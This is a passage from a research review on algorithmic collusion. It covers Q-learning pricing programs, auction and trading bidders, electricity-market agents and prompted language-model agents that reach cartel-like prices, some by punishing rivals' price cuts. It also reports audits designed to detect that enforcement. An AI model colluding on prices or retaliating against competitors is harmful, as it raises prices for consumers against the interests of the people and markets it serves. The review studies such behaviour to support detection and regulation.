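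In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) instead had the sellers take turns setting prices. Their products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets the whole market, and each program responds only to its rival's current price. With few prices to choose from, the programs often reached high prices and sustained them by punishing price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they repeatedly undercut each other until one raised its price sharply. The cycles kept average prices above the competitive level, but they were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by behaving differently. The evidence that the programs learned an effective strategy is therefore weaker when they have more prices to choose from.

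### Whether the forced cut proves collusion

Den Boer and colleagues show with a small example that a response of this kind can come from a pair of policies that no competent seller would keep. In their example there are only two prices, high and low, and the sellers use these rules:

| Last period | Seller 1 now charges | Seller 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only seller 1 low | Low | Low |
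| Only seller 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an investigator forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Seller 1 loses from the cut if γ is above 0.27, so the test appears to show collusion. But seller 1 would never respond if seller 2 charged the low price forever, and the high price lasts only because seller 2 has not learned this.

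An investigator could expose this pair by forcing each seller in turn to cut its price. The example weakens the case for the word "collusion" more than it weakens the strategy claim. Seller 2 reacts to seller 1 in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable, so its policy is a contingent strategy even though the pair is not an equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each learned policy. In about half of their 1,000 runs, both programs were using that reply along the path they had settled on, and the average Δ in those runs was also 0.85. If neither program had reacted to the other's price, the best reply would have been to undercut, and prices would have ended near the competitive level. At least one program in most of these pairs must therefore have been following a strategy that depended on the other's price. In the other half of the runs, the programs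 were close to the best reply and lost only a fraction of a per cent of their profit on average by not using it. The evidence of a strategy in those runs comes mainly from the forced price cuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), a preliminary draft, found that a forced price cut can lose money even when the rival cannot respond to it. Each program's only input was its own last price, yet over 100 runs prices and profits ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, the other kept pricing as before. The program that had made the cut then lowered its price further and lost profit for a few periods before raising its price again.

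His explanation is that experimentation fades, so late in training a program almost never tries two random prices in a row. If it happens to undercut its rival once, it returns to its learned policy in the next period, and that policy sets a very low price after any cut. The losses that follow make undercutting appear unprofitable. The program would have to experiment twice in a row to discover that it could have kept undercutting without risk.

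Courthoud notes that this behaviour fits a common definition of collusion, in which firms' strategies reward keeping prices high and punish lowering them. Under the definitions used here, however, it is a fixed rule and supports only the outcome claim. A deviation test must therefore record whether the rival changes its price as well as whether the price cut is profitable. In the 2020 study, the rival program does change its price, and the cut is unprofitable.

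For the same reason, Courthoud proposed a different test. He keeps one program's policy fixed and retrains the other from scratch, letting it try random prices as much as it did the first time. In his simulations, if the two programs had been charging high prices, the retrained program found a more profitable policy, whether or not they could see each other's prices. If the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining did not raise the program's profit.

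Retraining detects policies that a patient opponent can exploit. If two programs punished every kind of deviation well enough to deter it, retraining would find nothing to exploit, and the test would classify them as competitive. Courthoud also considers the test impractical for real firms, because retraining is expensive and every other program in the market would have to stop learning while it took place. He instead tried retraining one program on records of its own recent sales. The program switched to lower prices, but the gain in profit was noisy and, when the programs could see each other's prices, not significant.

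### Timescales and committed rivals

Den Boer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the high prices arrive too late to matter. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a profit earned in period 165 is worth about 0.0002 of the same profit today, and all later profits add less than 0.1 per cent to the discounted total. The programs set nearly every price at random during those first 165 periods and need at least 400,000 periods to settle.

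Random pricing is profitable in this simulation, with a Δ of about 0.5, because most of the 15 prices on the list are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues used a list centred on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22 per cent less than competitive pricing would have. For a firm that discounts at this rate, the choice of list therefore determines nearly all of the gain or loss.

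The discount factor, γ, and the length of training are hard to reconcile. At an interest rate of about 5 per cent a year, a γ of 0.95 suits a firm that changes its price once a year, and 850,000 periods would then take 850,000 years. If a firm changes its price every five minutes, the same training takes about eight years, but the firm should use a γ extremely close to 1 and might well care about profits that far away. Den Boer and colleagues found that, in a version with only two prices, the share of Q-learning runs that ended in collusive strategies fell towards zero as γ approached 1, and giving the programs longer to experiment did not prevent this.

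The two-price version also shows why learning is slow. While a rival sets most of its prices at random, charging a high price in one round does little to make the rival charge one in the next, so cooperating brings no gain. One strategy that can support high prices is win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise. It becomes an equilibrium only when the share of random prices has fallen below about 29 per cent. After that, both programs must happen to charge the high price together, often enough and close enough in time to learn to keep charging it, while random prices are becoming rarer.

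In 1,000 runs of this version, 41 per cent of pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2 per cent learned to charge the high price until someone cut it and the low price from then on, and 4 per cent always charged the low price. The remaining 53 per cent reached no equilibrium, although many of them still charged high prices much of the time. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not learn to collude "systematically", the word used in the 2020 study. The two sets of results are fairly similar, since that study also found equilibria in only about half of its runs. The hypothesis requires only that some programs learn contingent strategies without instruction, but a regulator would also want to know how often they do so.

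They also object that both firms must commit to the same software. The simulated programs start learning at the same moment with the same settings and the same list of prices. The initial estimates and the list of prices are both calculated from the demand formula, which a real firm would not have, although Calvano and colleagues say the programs know nothing about the market beforehand. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with unfamiliar opponents, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which shows how much the result depends on the pairing. It rose again within a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its former level.

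Den Boer and colleagues then asked whether a firm would want such software at all. They compared it with Exp3, a standard method that comes to favour whichever prices have earned the most and ignores what the rival charges. They used a version of the index that counts discounted profit from the first period. With γ at 0.9999, two Q-learning programs each scored 0.49. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its rival fell to 0.26. However, the comparison covers about 84,500 periods, at the end of which a Q-learning program still sets 71 per cent of its prices at random. The result shows that a firm would be unwise to train such a program on its real customers, but it is little evidence of how a fully trained one would perform.

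### High prices from the way programs learn

Other researchers have found ways for prices to rise without punishment. Klein summarises a study by Hansen, Misra and Pai, whose programs favour whichever price still has the best chance of being the most profitable. If demand is not too noisy, two such programs tend to favour the same prices at the same time, so their experiments become correlated and they fail to learn that undercutting is profitable.

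In the example of the two shops, each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If the shops happen to move their prices together, a shop that raises its price by 1 sees its sales fall by only 1, because its rival's increase sends some customers back. The shop would infer from its records that it sells 12 minus its price, which makes the most profitable price appear to be 6, exactly the monopoly price. If the shops experimented independently, each would see its sales fall by 2 and would learn to undercut. Neither shop is deterring the other, so this mechanism, too, supports only the outcome claim.

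Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related effect in which the two programs' learning becomes coupled, so their estimates rise and fall together. Abada and Lambin, who simulated traders in an energy market, point to insufficient exploration: the programs stop experimenting before they find a better strategy. Calvano and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation of their own case, because Δ tended to be highest when the programs experimented for longer and learned more gradually, and equilibria became more common with more experimentation.

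The sophistication of a learning algorithm does not by itself predict whether it will collude. One reply to the critics is that Q-learning is crude, because it updates one estimate at a time, and that better methods might learn to collude faster. Calvano and colleagues suggest methods that also adjust the estimates for similar prices. But better learning can also make prices more competitive. According to den Boer and colleagues, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when the programs also worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not charged. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov likewise report that more sophisticated programs tend to defect to competitive prices. Den Boer and colleagues also cite studies that find signs of collusion among more advanced learners.

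Den Boer and colleagues expect that someone could build a program that colludes with willing rivals and competes well against the rest. They think it would need one component to collude, another to compete, and a third to choose between them, and they cite two such designs that den Boer co-authored. The designers would have intended the resulting strategy, as with a price-matching rule written by hand, so a successful design would not support the hypothesis.

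### Algorithms against human players

All these studies compare the programs' prices with a theoretical competitive price, but human sellers also collude tacitly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares programs with human sellers directly. In its market, two or three sellers offer an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who buy from the cheapest seller and will pay up to 4. Sellers set a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

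He ran ten million simulations for each market size and chose one Q-learning program to represent what a firm might deploy. It had to be profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after a disruption. He then recruited 313 people, some of whom set prices against each other or against the program, which had stopped learning. The others received the program's profits, because players might have treated it differently if nobody benefited from its sales.

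Markets with two programs were always more collusive than two-seller markets that included people. When one person faced one program, prices were similar to those between two people. In three-seller markets, having one program and two people made the market more competitive than having only people. As more sellers used the program, prices could rise above those in all-human markets, mainly when the people were inexperienced. The most successful programs had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy, as in den Boer and colleagues' two-price version.

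Werner's design partly answers the objection about time, because a firm could train its program in a simulated market and deploy it when it was ready. He points out that developers already train game-playing programs this way. Den Boer and colleagues had already argued that the comparison with board games fails, because the rules of a game are known, while a firm can learn what its customers want only by selling to them. Werner's program had the advantage of practising in the same market in which it later competed. His mixed markets also partly support the critics' view that the programs need partners of their own kind, because one program did not raise prices when it faced people.

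How he chose the program also matters to the question of intent. A firm that tried thousands of programs and kept the one best at returning to high prices after a disruption would be selecting for collusion, even if every program was designed only to maximise profit. As with the firm that tests two recommenders, the strategy would be at least partly intended if the firm understood what it was selecting for.

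### From simulated sellers to deployed software

The disagreement remained unresolved in 2025 and 2026. In the version of their critique *Artificial Collusion* that the journal Management Science accepted, den Boer and his co-authors maintain that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm. They add that the level of synchronisation it requires suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. They consider it unsettled whether programs could threaten competition by learning to collude on their own. Werner, in a draft of December 2025, cites their work as a discussion of the limits of Q-learning but defends the method as popular, relevant to real pricing and easy to interpret. Researchers have also asked similar questions about automated bidding and trading, and about language-model agents, which a four-part audit examined in 2026.

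In a 2022 paper, Den Boer and colleagues had also objected to the word "autonomous", arguing that all algorithmic collusion is pre-programmed because the equations of Q-learning already contain the collusive equilibria, and a careful reader could have found them in advance. But they accept that a well-meaning programmer could build in collusion without knowing it, which is all the strategy claim requires.

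Simulations provide unusually clear evidence that pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. The researchers wrote the entire objective, which contains only the program's own profit. They can also read the finished policy and see what it would charge in situations that never arose, and some of these policies punish price cuts.

The simulated programs are a poor guide to whether firms use software that behaves like this. Klein thinks it unlikely that any firm sets prices entirely by Q-learning. Werner cites a survey of the pricing tools offered to sellers on sites such as Amazon, in which 27 per cent of the tools were said to use self-learning algorithms and 44 per cent relied on simpler methods such as fixed rules. There is evidence from real markets that prices rose after petrol stations adopted pricing software, but the researchers could not see the algorithms. Calvano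 and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could combine the two kinds of evidence by demanding a firm's program and testing it in a close simulation of the market where it operates.

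## Simulations of bidding and trading algorithms

Pricing programs can often access their rivals' prices. A program that bids for advertising space may be told only whether it won, and a trading program receives a market price that reflects everyone's combined orders. Economists have simulated bidding and trading programs to test whether they can still reach cartel-like profits with so little information about each other.

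### Two ways to run an auction

The highest bidder wins a first-price auction and pays its own bid, whereas in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two advertisers each value a slot at 1, and one bids 0.60 while the other bids 0.40. The higher bidder gains 0.40 in the first-price auction and 0.60 in the second-price auction. Bidding 0.45 instead would have increased its gain in the first-price auction but made no difference in the second-price auction, where its rival's bid sets the price.

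*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) uses this example with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and ties settled at random. In both formats, the competitive outcome is then that both advertisers bid 0.95, and each wins half the time and earns 0.025 per auction on average. If both bid 0.05 instead, each earns 0.475 and the seller gets almost nothing.

Advertisers usually give an automated bidder a goal and let it set the bids. Google says its Smart Bidding tools use machine learning to optimise for conversions, such as sales, or for their value. According to *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026), bidders also work under long-term constraints, such as a budget or a target return on spending, and the platform that runs the auction often supplies the bidder. Such a platform would lose revenue when the programs it wrote bid low, so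 it is unlikely to have intended the low bids.

### Why low bids persist in one format

Banchio and Skrzypacz let two Q-learning programs bid against each other. Unlike the pricing programs, these had no memory of earlier auctions. Each program estimated the value of each of the 19 possible bids and usually made the bid with the highest estimate. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the programs settled on bids of 0.95 in the second-price format. In the first-price format they settled on much lower bids, which varied from run to run. The seller's average revenue there was 0.24, which corresponds to about 0.79 on the profit index from the pricing simulations.

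Bids can stay low even though the programs cannot punish each other. Suppose both bid 0.30, which earns each of them 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every auction, earns 0.65 and switches to that bid. Its rival now earns nothing and starts trying other bids. If the rival also settles on 0.35, each program wins half the time and earns only 0.325 on average. Over time, 0.35 proves less profitable for both than 0.30 was. If they happen to try lower bids at the same time, they can return to 0.30.

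In the second-price format, a program that beats a rival's bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. Lowering a winning bid therefore doesn't reduce the price, and bids rise to the maximum.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. Restricting the programs to neighbouring bids changed little, which counts against the idea that random experiments rarely find a profitable bid in the first-price format. Programs that started with low bids in the second-price format went back to competing if they experimented enough. When the programs continued experimenting at a low rate for 100 million auctions, first-price bids kept moving among several low levels, so the programs had not simply stopped learning too early.

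These results mainly support the outcome claim. Once learning stops, each program follows a fixed rule, repeating the same bid whatever its rival does. The case is less clear while learning continues, because a program that keeps losing eventually raises its bid, which limits what its rival can gain by outbidding it. But any learning bidder would do that, including the ones that ended up competing.

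In 2019 Google changed the auctions in Ad Manager, its system for selling display advertisements, from second-price to first-price, and began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their programs this information and let them update all 19 estimates after every auction, including those for bids they had not made. Bids rose to about 0.90. When the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would earn nothing, so the estimate for 0.30 falls sharply and the programs no longer return to that bid. The result is consistent with Google's decision to share the minimum winning bid, but it does not show that real bidders had been keeping their bids low.

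### Results that change with the bidding program

Later simulations found that low bids occur under much narrower conditions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that they depend on how the Q-learning estimates are set. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started these estimates at an optimistic level so that the programs would try every bid. Bids were also significantly higher when a Q-learning program faced one that used Exp3, which favours the bids that have earned the most so far.

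In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format barely affected revenue in the baseline experiment with Q-learning bidders. Second-price auctions raised more revenue when the bidders were contextual bandits, which learn what works best in the circumstances they observe. First-price auctions raised more when the bidders paced their spending to stay within a budget. Many real advertisers have budgets, so identifying the safer format requires knowing what software the bidders use.

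Low bids can also benefit shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates sellers whose programs choose both product prices and advertising bids. The programs learn to bid low, which reduces the cost of making a sale, and prices can end up below the competitive level, at the platform's expense.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of learning programs ends up competing. A program belongs to this class if it almost never takes an action when some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. Exp3 and several other standard methods belong to it, even if they store recent prices. When two such programs sell in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, they charge close to the competitive price nearly all the time. Q-learning is not in the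 class because it also counts future profit, which can lead it to pass up a price cut that would raise profit today.

Their result on collusion concerns prices, but the underlying theorem covers any game with a finite number of actions. It rules out every action that some other action always beats, and the same test then applies to the actions that remain. In the second-price auction from the example, 0.95 earns more than 0.05 whatever the rival bids. Once 0.05 is ruled out, 0.95 also earns more than 0.10 against every remaining bid, and so on until only 0.95 is left. In the first-price auction, no bid beats another against every possible rival bid, so the theorem rules out nothing and low bids remain possible.

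### Informed traders in a noisy market

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of trading on private information in 1985. One trader knows what an asset is worth. Other people buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash. A market maker, which takes the other side of the trades, sees only the total of these orders and uses it to set the price. A large total suggests somebody knows the asset is worth more, so the price rises. The informed trader can hide among the random orders, but it still limits how much it buys, because every extra unit raises the price it pays.

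With two informed traders, how much each holds back depends on how much they compete. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual and every unit ordered raises the price by 1. If each trader places the best order given the other's, both order 4, the price rises by 8, and each earns 16. A cartel would keep orders small, as colluding shops keep prices high. Each trader would order 3, the price would rise by 6, and each would earn 18. Either trader could then order 4.5 and earn about 20 at the other's expense.

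*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders in a market model with two Q-learning programs. A new asset arrives in every period, and each program sees the new asset's value and the previous asset's price and value. The model also includes investors who ignore news and buy when the price falls below its usual level. When there are many of these investors, the programs can place large orders without moving the price much, so the price reflects the programs' orders more than the random orders.

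### Punishment and bad luck

When random orders are small and many investors ignore news, one can tell fairly well from the last price whether the other program traded aggressively. In these markets the programs learned to place restrained orders after a moderate price movement and large ones after a big one. The profit index averaged about 0.75, which meant profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

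Dou and colleagues then disturbed the finished programs with an unexpected random order. The programs did not respond on average to an order 0.25 per cent the size of a program's usual order. After orders of 2.5, 11.5 or 15 per cent, they traded aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time. Such a threshold is typical of a punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point should react more to a larger shock. Forcing one program to trade aggressively for a period earned it extra profit at first, but both programs then traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the index fell to zero.

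In markets with large random orders, a program can infer almost nothing about the other program from the last price, so punishment cannot work. Profits were still well above the competitive level, and they rose as the random orders grew larger. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the way the programs learn from luck. Suppose a program places a large order to buy. If the random orders are also purchases, the price overshoots and the program makes a heavy loss. It lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the random orders are sales, the program makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it then repeats the order and the estimate comes down with experience. Good and bad luck both affect large orders more, so the programs tend to abandon them and keep the small orders that a cartel would choose. The same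 thing happened when few investors ignored news, even if random orders were small.

Forcing one program to deviate distinguishes the two cases. When Dou and colleagues forced a program in the noisy market to trade aggressively, it earned more and the other program did not respond. Each program there follows a fixed rule towards its rival, and only its own mistaken estimate keeps it from trading more, so this is only an unintended outcome. The programs that punish deviations support the strategy claim because they follow a contingent strategy that nobody intended.

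Dou and colleagues call both cases collusion because their definition requires only profits above the competitive level and the option of a profitable deviation that would hurt the others. They accept that the noisy case may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terms. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues themselves deny any agreement or intent. This objection to the label is reasonable, but it does not affect the strategy claim.

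Learning time is a more serious problem here than in the pricing simulations. The trading programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. This would avoid the long wait in the real market, but a fund would have to guess what its rivals' programs were like, and Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did much worse at first against unfamiliar opponents.

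### Electricity markets

A power station can charge high prices simply because the lines that bring in cheaper electricity are full. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to distinguish this advantage from tacit collusion. They simulated a network with seven connection points and four generators. In each round, the generators submit offers, the market selects the cheapest supply the lines can carry, and each location gets its own price. The generators' bidding programs use neural networks to learn how far to raise offers above cost. They receive all the local prices but not each other's offers.

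The researchers trained the programs for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings. Each setting combined a network with or without line limits, one of three levels of demand, and one of three degrees of difference between the generators' costs. In the most equal case, every generator's cost was 20 euros per megawatt-hour, and in the least equal, costs ranged from 1 to 40 euros. Without line limits, prices were modestly above the competitive level. With line limits, markups were substantially higher, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

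Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then applied three tests to three of the settings with line limits:

1. They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and checked whether the others lowered their offers for a while and then raised them again.
2. They retrained the programs with very little memory and a very low discount factor, expecting prices to fall.
3. They let the generators take turns making their most profitable offer, and checked whether the first to deviate gained at first but later earned less than before.

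They judge that two settings passed all three tests. Both had low demand, one with medium cost differences and the other with high cost differences. The remaining setting, with medium demand and high cost differences, failed all three, and they attribute its high prices to the generators' positions in the network.

The second test needs a more cautious reading because offers did not consistently fall when the programs lost their memory and foresight. The programs did stop responding to a forced deviation, which Seredyński and Tsaousoglou counted as support. The programs in those two settings had therefore learned to punish, but the high prices did not clearly depend on punishment. In the trading simulation, by contrast, the extra profit disappeared when the programs lost the information they needed to punish.

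The conditions that favour collusion in this market are also unclear. Markups were highest when demand was high and costs were similar, but punishment appeared when demand was low and costs were unequal. The researchers tested only three settings, chosen partly because they looked suspicious, and describe the results as an alarm bell rather than as conclusive.

### Changing the rules

The low bids in first-price auctions depend more directly on the rules than the other results do. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, the auctioneer can eliminate them by switching to the second-price format or by revealing the lowest bid that would have won. Other changes helped less. A minimum price of 0.20 removed the lowest bids but otherwise changed the pattern little. A third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

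A stock exchange has fewer options. Hiding past prices would prevent punishment, but traders need those prices for other reasons. Extra random trading would also prevent punishment, but the programs would still end up with high profits, through bad luck instead. In the electricity simulation, removing the line limits reduced markups, but doing this on a real network would require building more capacity. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou leave changes to the market's rules for later research.

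Rules that stop simple bidding programs from keeping prices low in advertising auctions may not work on programs that remember past results, and could even make it easier for them to keep prices low. Programs with memory could take turns winning. In a second-price auction, the program whose turn it is would bid 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the winner would pay 0.05, while a program that won out of turn would have to pay 0.95. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, this arrangement can hold with a discount factor as low as 0.03, whereas matching low bids in a first-price auction requires about 0.49. They also warn that revealing the winning bid could help programs with memory to coordinate.

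## Experiments with language-model agents

Q-learning programs are an unlikely choice for real firms because they need long training. A large language model avoids most of this because its developer has already trained it on a great deal of text, and a shop owner could set it to work by describing the job in a few sentences. But researchers can't read its policy from a table, as Calvano and colleagues could with their Q-learning programs, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it would do after a price cut. They disagree about how to do that.

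### Two prompts, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price in the market that Calvano and colleagues had simulated. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its product's cost, its own notes from the previous period, and up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

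Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Both told the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. The profit prompt added only that the agent should not undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales volume, and it allowed risky or aggressive experiments. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

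Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and profits were a little over halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The extra hint about demand does not explain the gap, because new agents given either prompt answered yes every time they were asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more.

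An instruction may also not have the effect an economist would expect. Sellers who care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, drew more attention to it.

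In first-price auctions, agents' profits depended largely on the wording of their prompts. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits when they win earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent.

High prices were also not the best response to every rival. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more. A firm that compared the two prompts against such a rival would have a reason to switch to the undercutting prompt.

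Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and profits were about 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. The effect was still present after two years of model development, but it was smaller than with GPT-4.

In these experiments, people told the agents to pursue profit, and nobody trained them for this market. Nobody told the agents to charge high prices, and the high prices did not result from rewards in the experiment. This is enough to support the outcome claim but not the strategy claim.

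### Did notes about price wars raise prices?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt, and these agents charged more.

A model's written reasoning may not determine its price, so the researchers tested the connection by changing the agent's notes. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked it to set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. It rose by 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and by 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. When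 the inserted sentence recommended undercutting, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the other notes cannot explain both the rise and the fall, so the content of the sentence must have mattered.

The effect was real, but the increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars is at most one cause among several. The experiment shows how an agent responds to a warning about retaliation, but not whether its rival would retaliate.

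Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how an agent's price varied with both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, when the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.01 lower. The link was even weaker with the undercutting prompt. They interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that only maximises its current profit also tends to lower its price after a competitor does, so the prices would move together even if neither seller was trying to deter the other.

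### Agents that differ from each other

Identical agents may be unusually good at settling on a high price together. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made the agents differ in one respect at a time. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. They varied an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and its information by limiting its access to competitors' past prices.

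| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A large and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
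| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |

Most of the differences worked against high prices, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts, but the difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed, although they took much longer to settle than two models of equal size. Adding a third seller raised prices further but slowed convergence, and with five sellers the agents never sustained high prices.

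The result against Q-learning should be treated with caution because the mixed pairs had not settled on high prices within 1,000 periods, and Q-learning programs usually need far longer. Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to incompatible signals, as the Q-learning program cannot interpret the language model's attempts to establish a high price. The result still suggests that a firm could not count on reaching high prices by adopting a language model if its competitor used something else.

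Keppo and colleagues chose to measure only whether prices settled and how high they were. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that researchers cannot reliably observe what goes on inside a language model. Their approach is reasonable for deciding whether consumers need protection, but the remedy may depend on whether the agents have a strategy. Two agents that misread demand might need better information, but better information could help agents that punish price cuts to do so.

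Researchers have found similar outcomes beyond pricing. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell. The firms had memory but could not communicate directly, and they came to divide the market by specialising in different products. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which language-model agents could communicate and did so to collude.

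### An audit for punishment

Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices count as collusion only if somebody enforces them by punishing price cuts. They designed a four-part audit to check for this enforcement and applied it to Q-learning programs, prompted language models and language models they trained themselves. The agents either played the pricing game from the earlier studies or traded in a version of Kyle's market.

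The main part is a deviation test on two copies of the same market. Suppose both firms charge 1.81. Tran and Yu save the market at that point and, in one copy, force one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent, to 1.63, for a single period. Both copies then continue with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a language model's answers. Without shared seeds, the copies would normally differ even if no price were cut. If the other firm's next price is 1.63 in the copy with the cut and 1.81 in the copy without it, that firm has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

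In this market, a seller that only maximises its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a competitor's price cut, so a response above zero does not by itself show punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response and check whether the forced cut was profitable over the following periods.

The other parts of the audit guard against mistakes:

- **Placebos** are agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rival or a myopic agent. If a placebo produces the same pattern as the agent under test, the pattern is not evidence of collusion.
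- **Changes of scale** show whether an agent understands the market or follows a rule about numbers. If every cost and value is ten times as large, as it would be in another currency, a competent seller's price should also be ten times as large.
- **Positive controls** are agents known to punish, which the audit ought to detect.

Changing the scale is an effective test of a rule that Tran and Yu found in one of their trained models, which charged its cost plus 0.50. With a cost of 1, the rule gives a price of 1.50, almost exactly the competitive price. With a cost of 10, it gives 10.50, well below the competitive price of about 14.73. A researcher who saw only the first market would have concluded that the model had learned to compete.

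In one placebo test, a language model told to consider only its current profit still produced a positive link between its price and its rival's previous price. The estimate was 0.21, about twice what Fish and colleagues had found with the profit prompt. Such links, including those in the earlier regressions, are therefore weak evidence of punishment.

The positive controls mostly worked. Q-learning programs in the pricing game responded to a forced price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the deviating program lost money, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. The audit also detected punishment by language models instructed to punish, except in one case where the traders could see only the combined orders in the market. Random orders triggered punishment so often in that case that the traders' response to a real deviation was no longer clear. A negative result in a noisy market is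 therefore less informative.

Q-learning programs in the trading market earned profits close to halfway between the competitive and cartel levels without punishing deviations. A program that traded more aggressively increased its profits, and its rival did not react. Tran and Yu attribute the restrained trading to the mechanism that Dou and colleagues had described, in which programs abandon large orders after bad luck. When there was little random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. Dou and colleagues had reported a stronger effect, with deviation reducing a program's profits when random orders were small.

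### Prompted models mostly follow fixed rules

Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several others charged high prices, but those prices usually depended on the currency. Qwen3-8B, a small model, priced well above the monopoly level in the original currency and almost exactly at that level when all amounts were ten times as large. No equilibrium, competitive or collusive, changes in this way.

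In the trading market, an informed trader should place larger orders when there is more random trading. A lone Qwen3-8B trader ordered 0.66 units per unit of value in a quiet market, where the best order was 0.5, and only 0.82 in a busy one, where the best order was 2. Two such traders therefore looked very competitive in the quiet market and more restrained than a cartel in the busy one, although their behaviour had barely changed. Of 140 deviation tests on traders not instructed to punish, 2 showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

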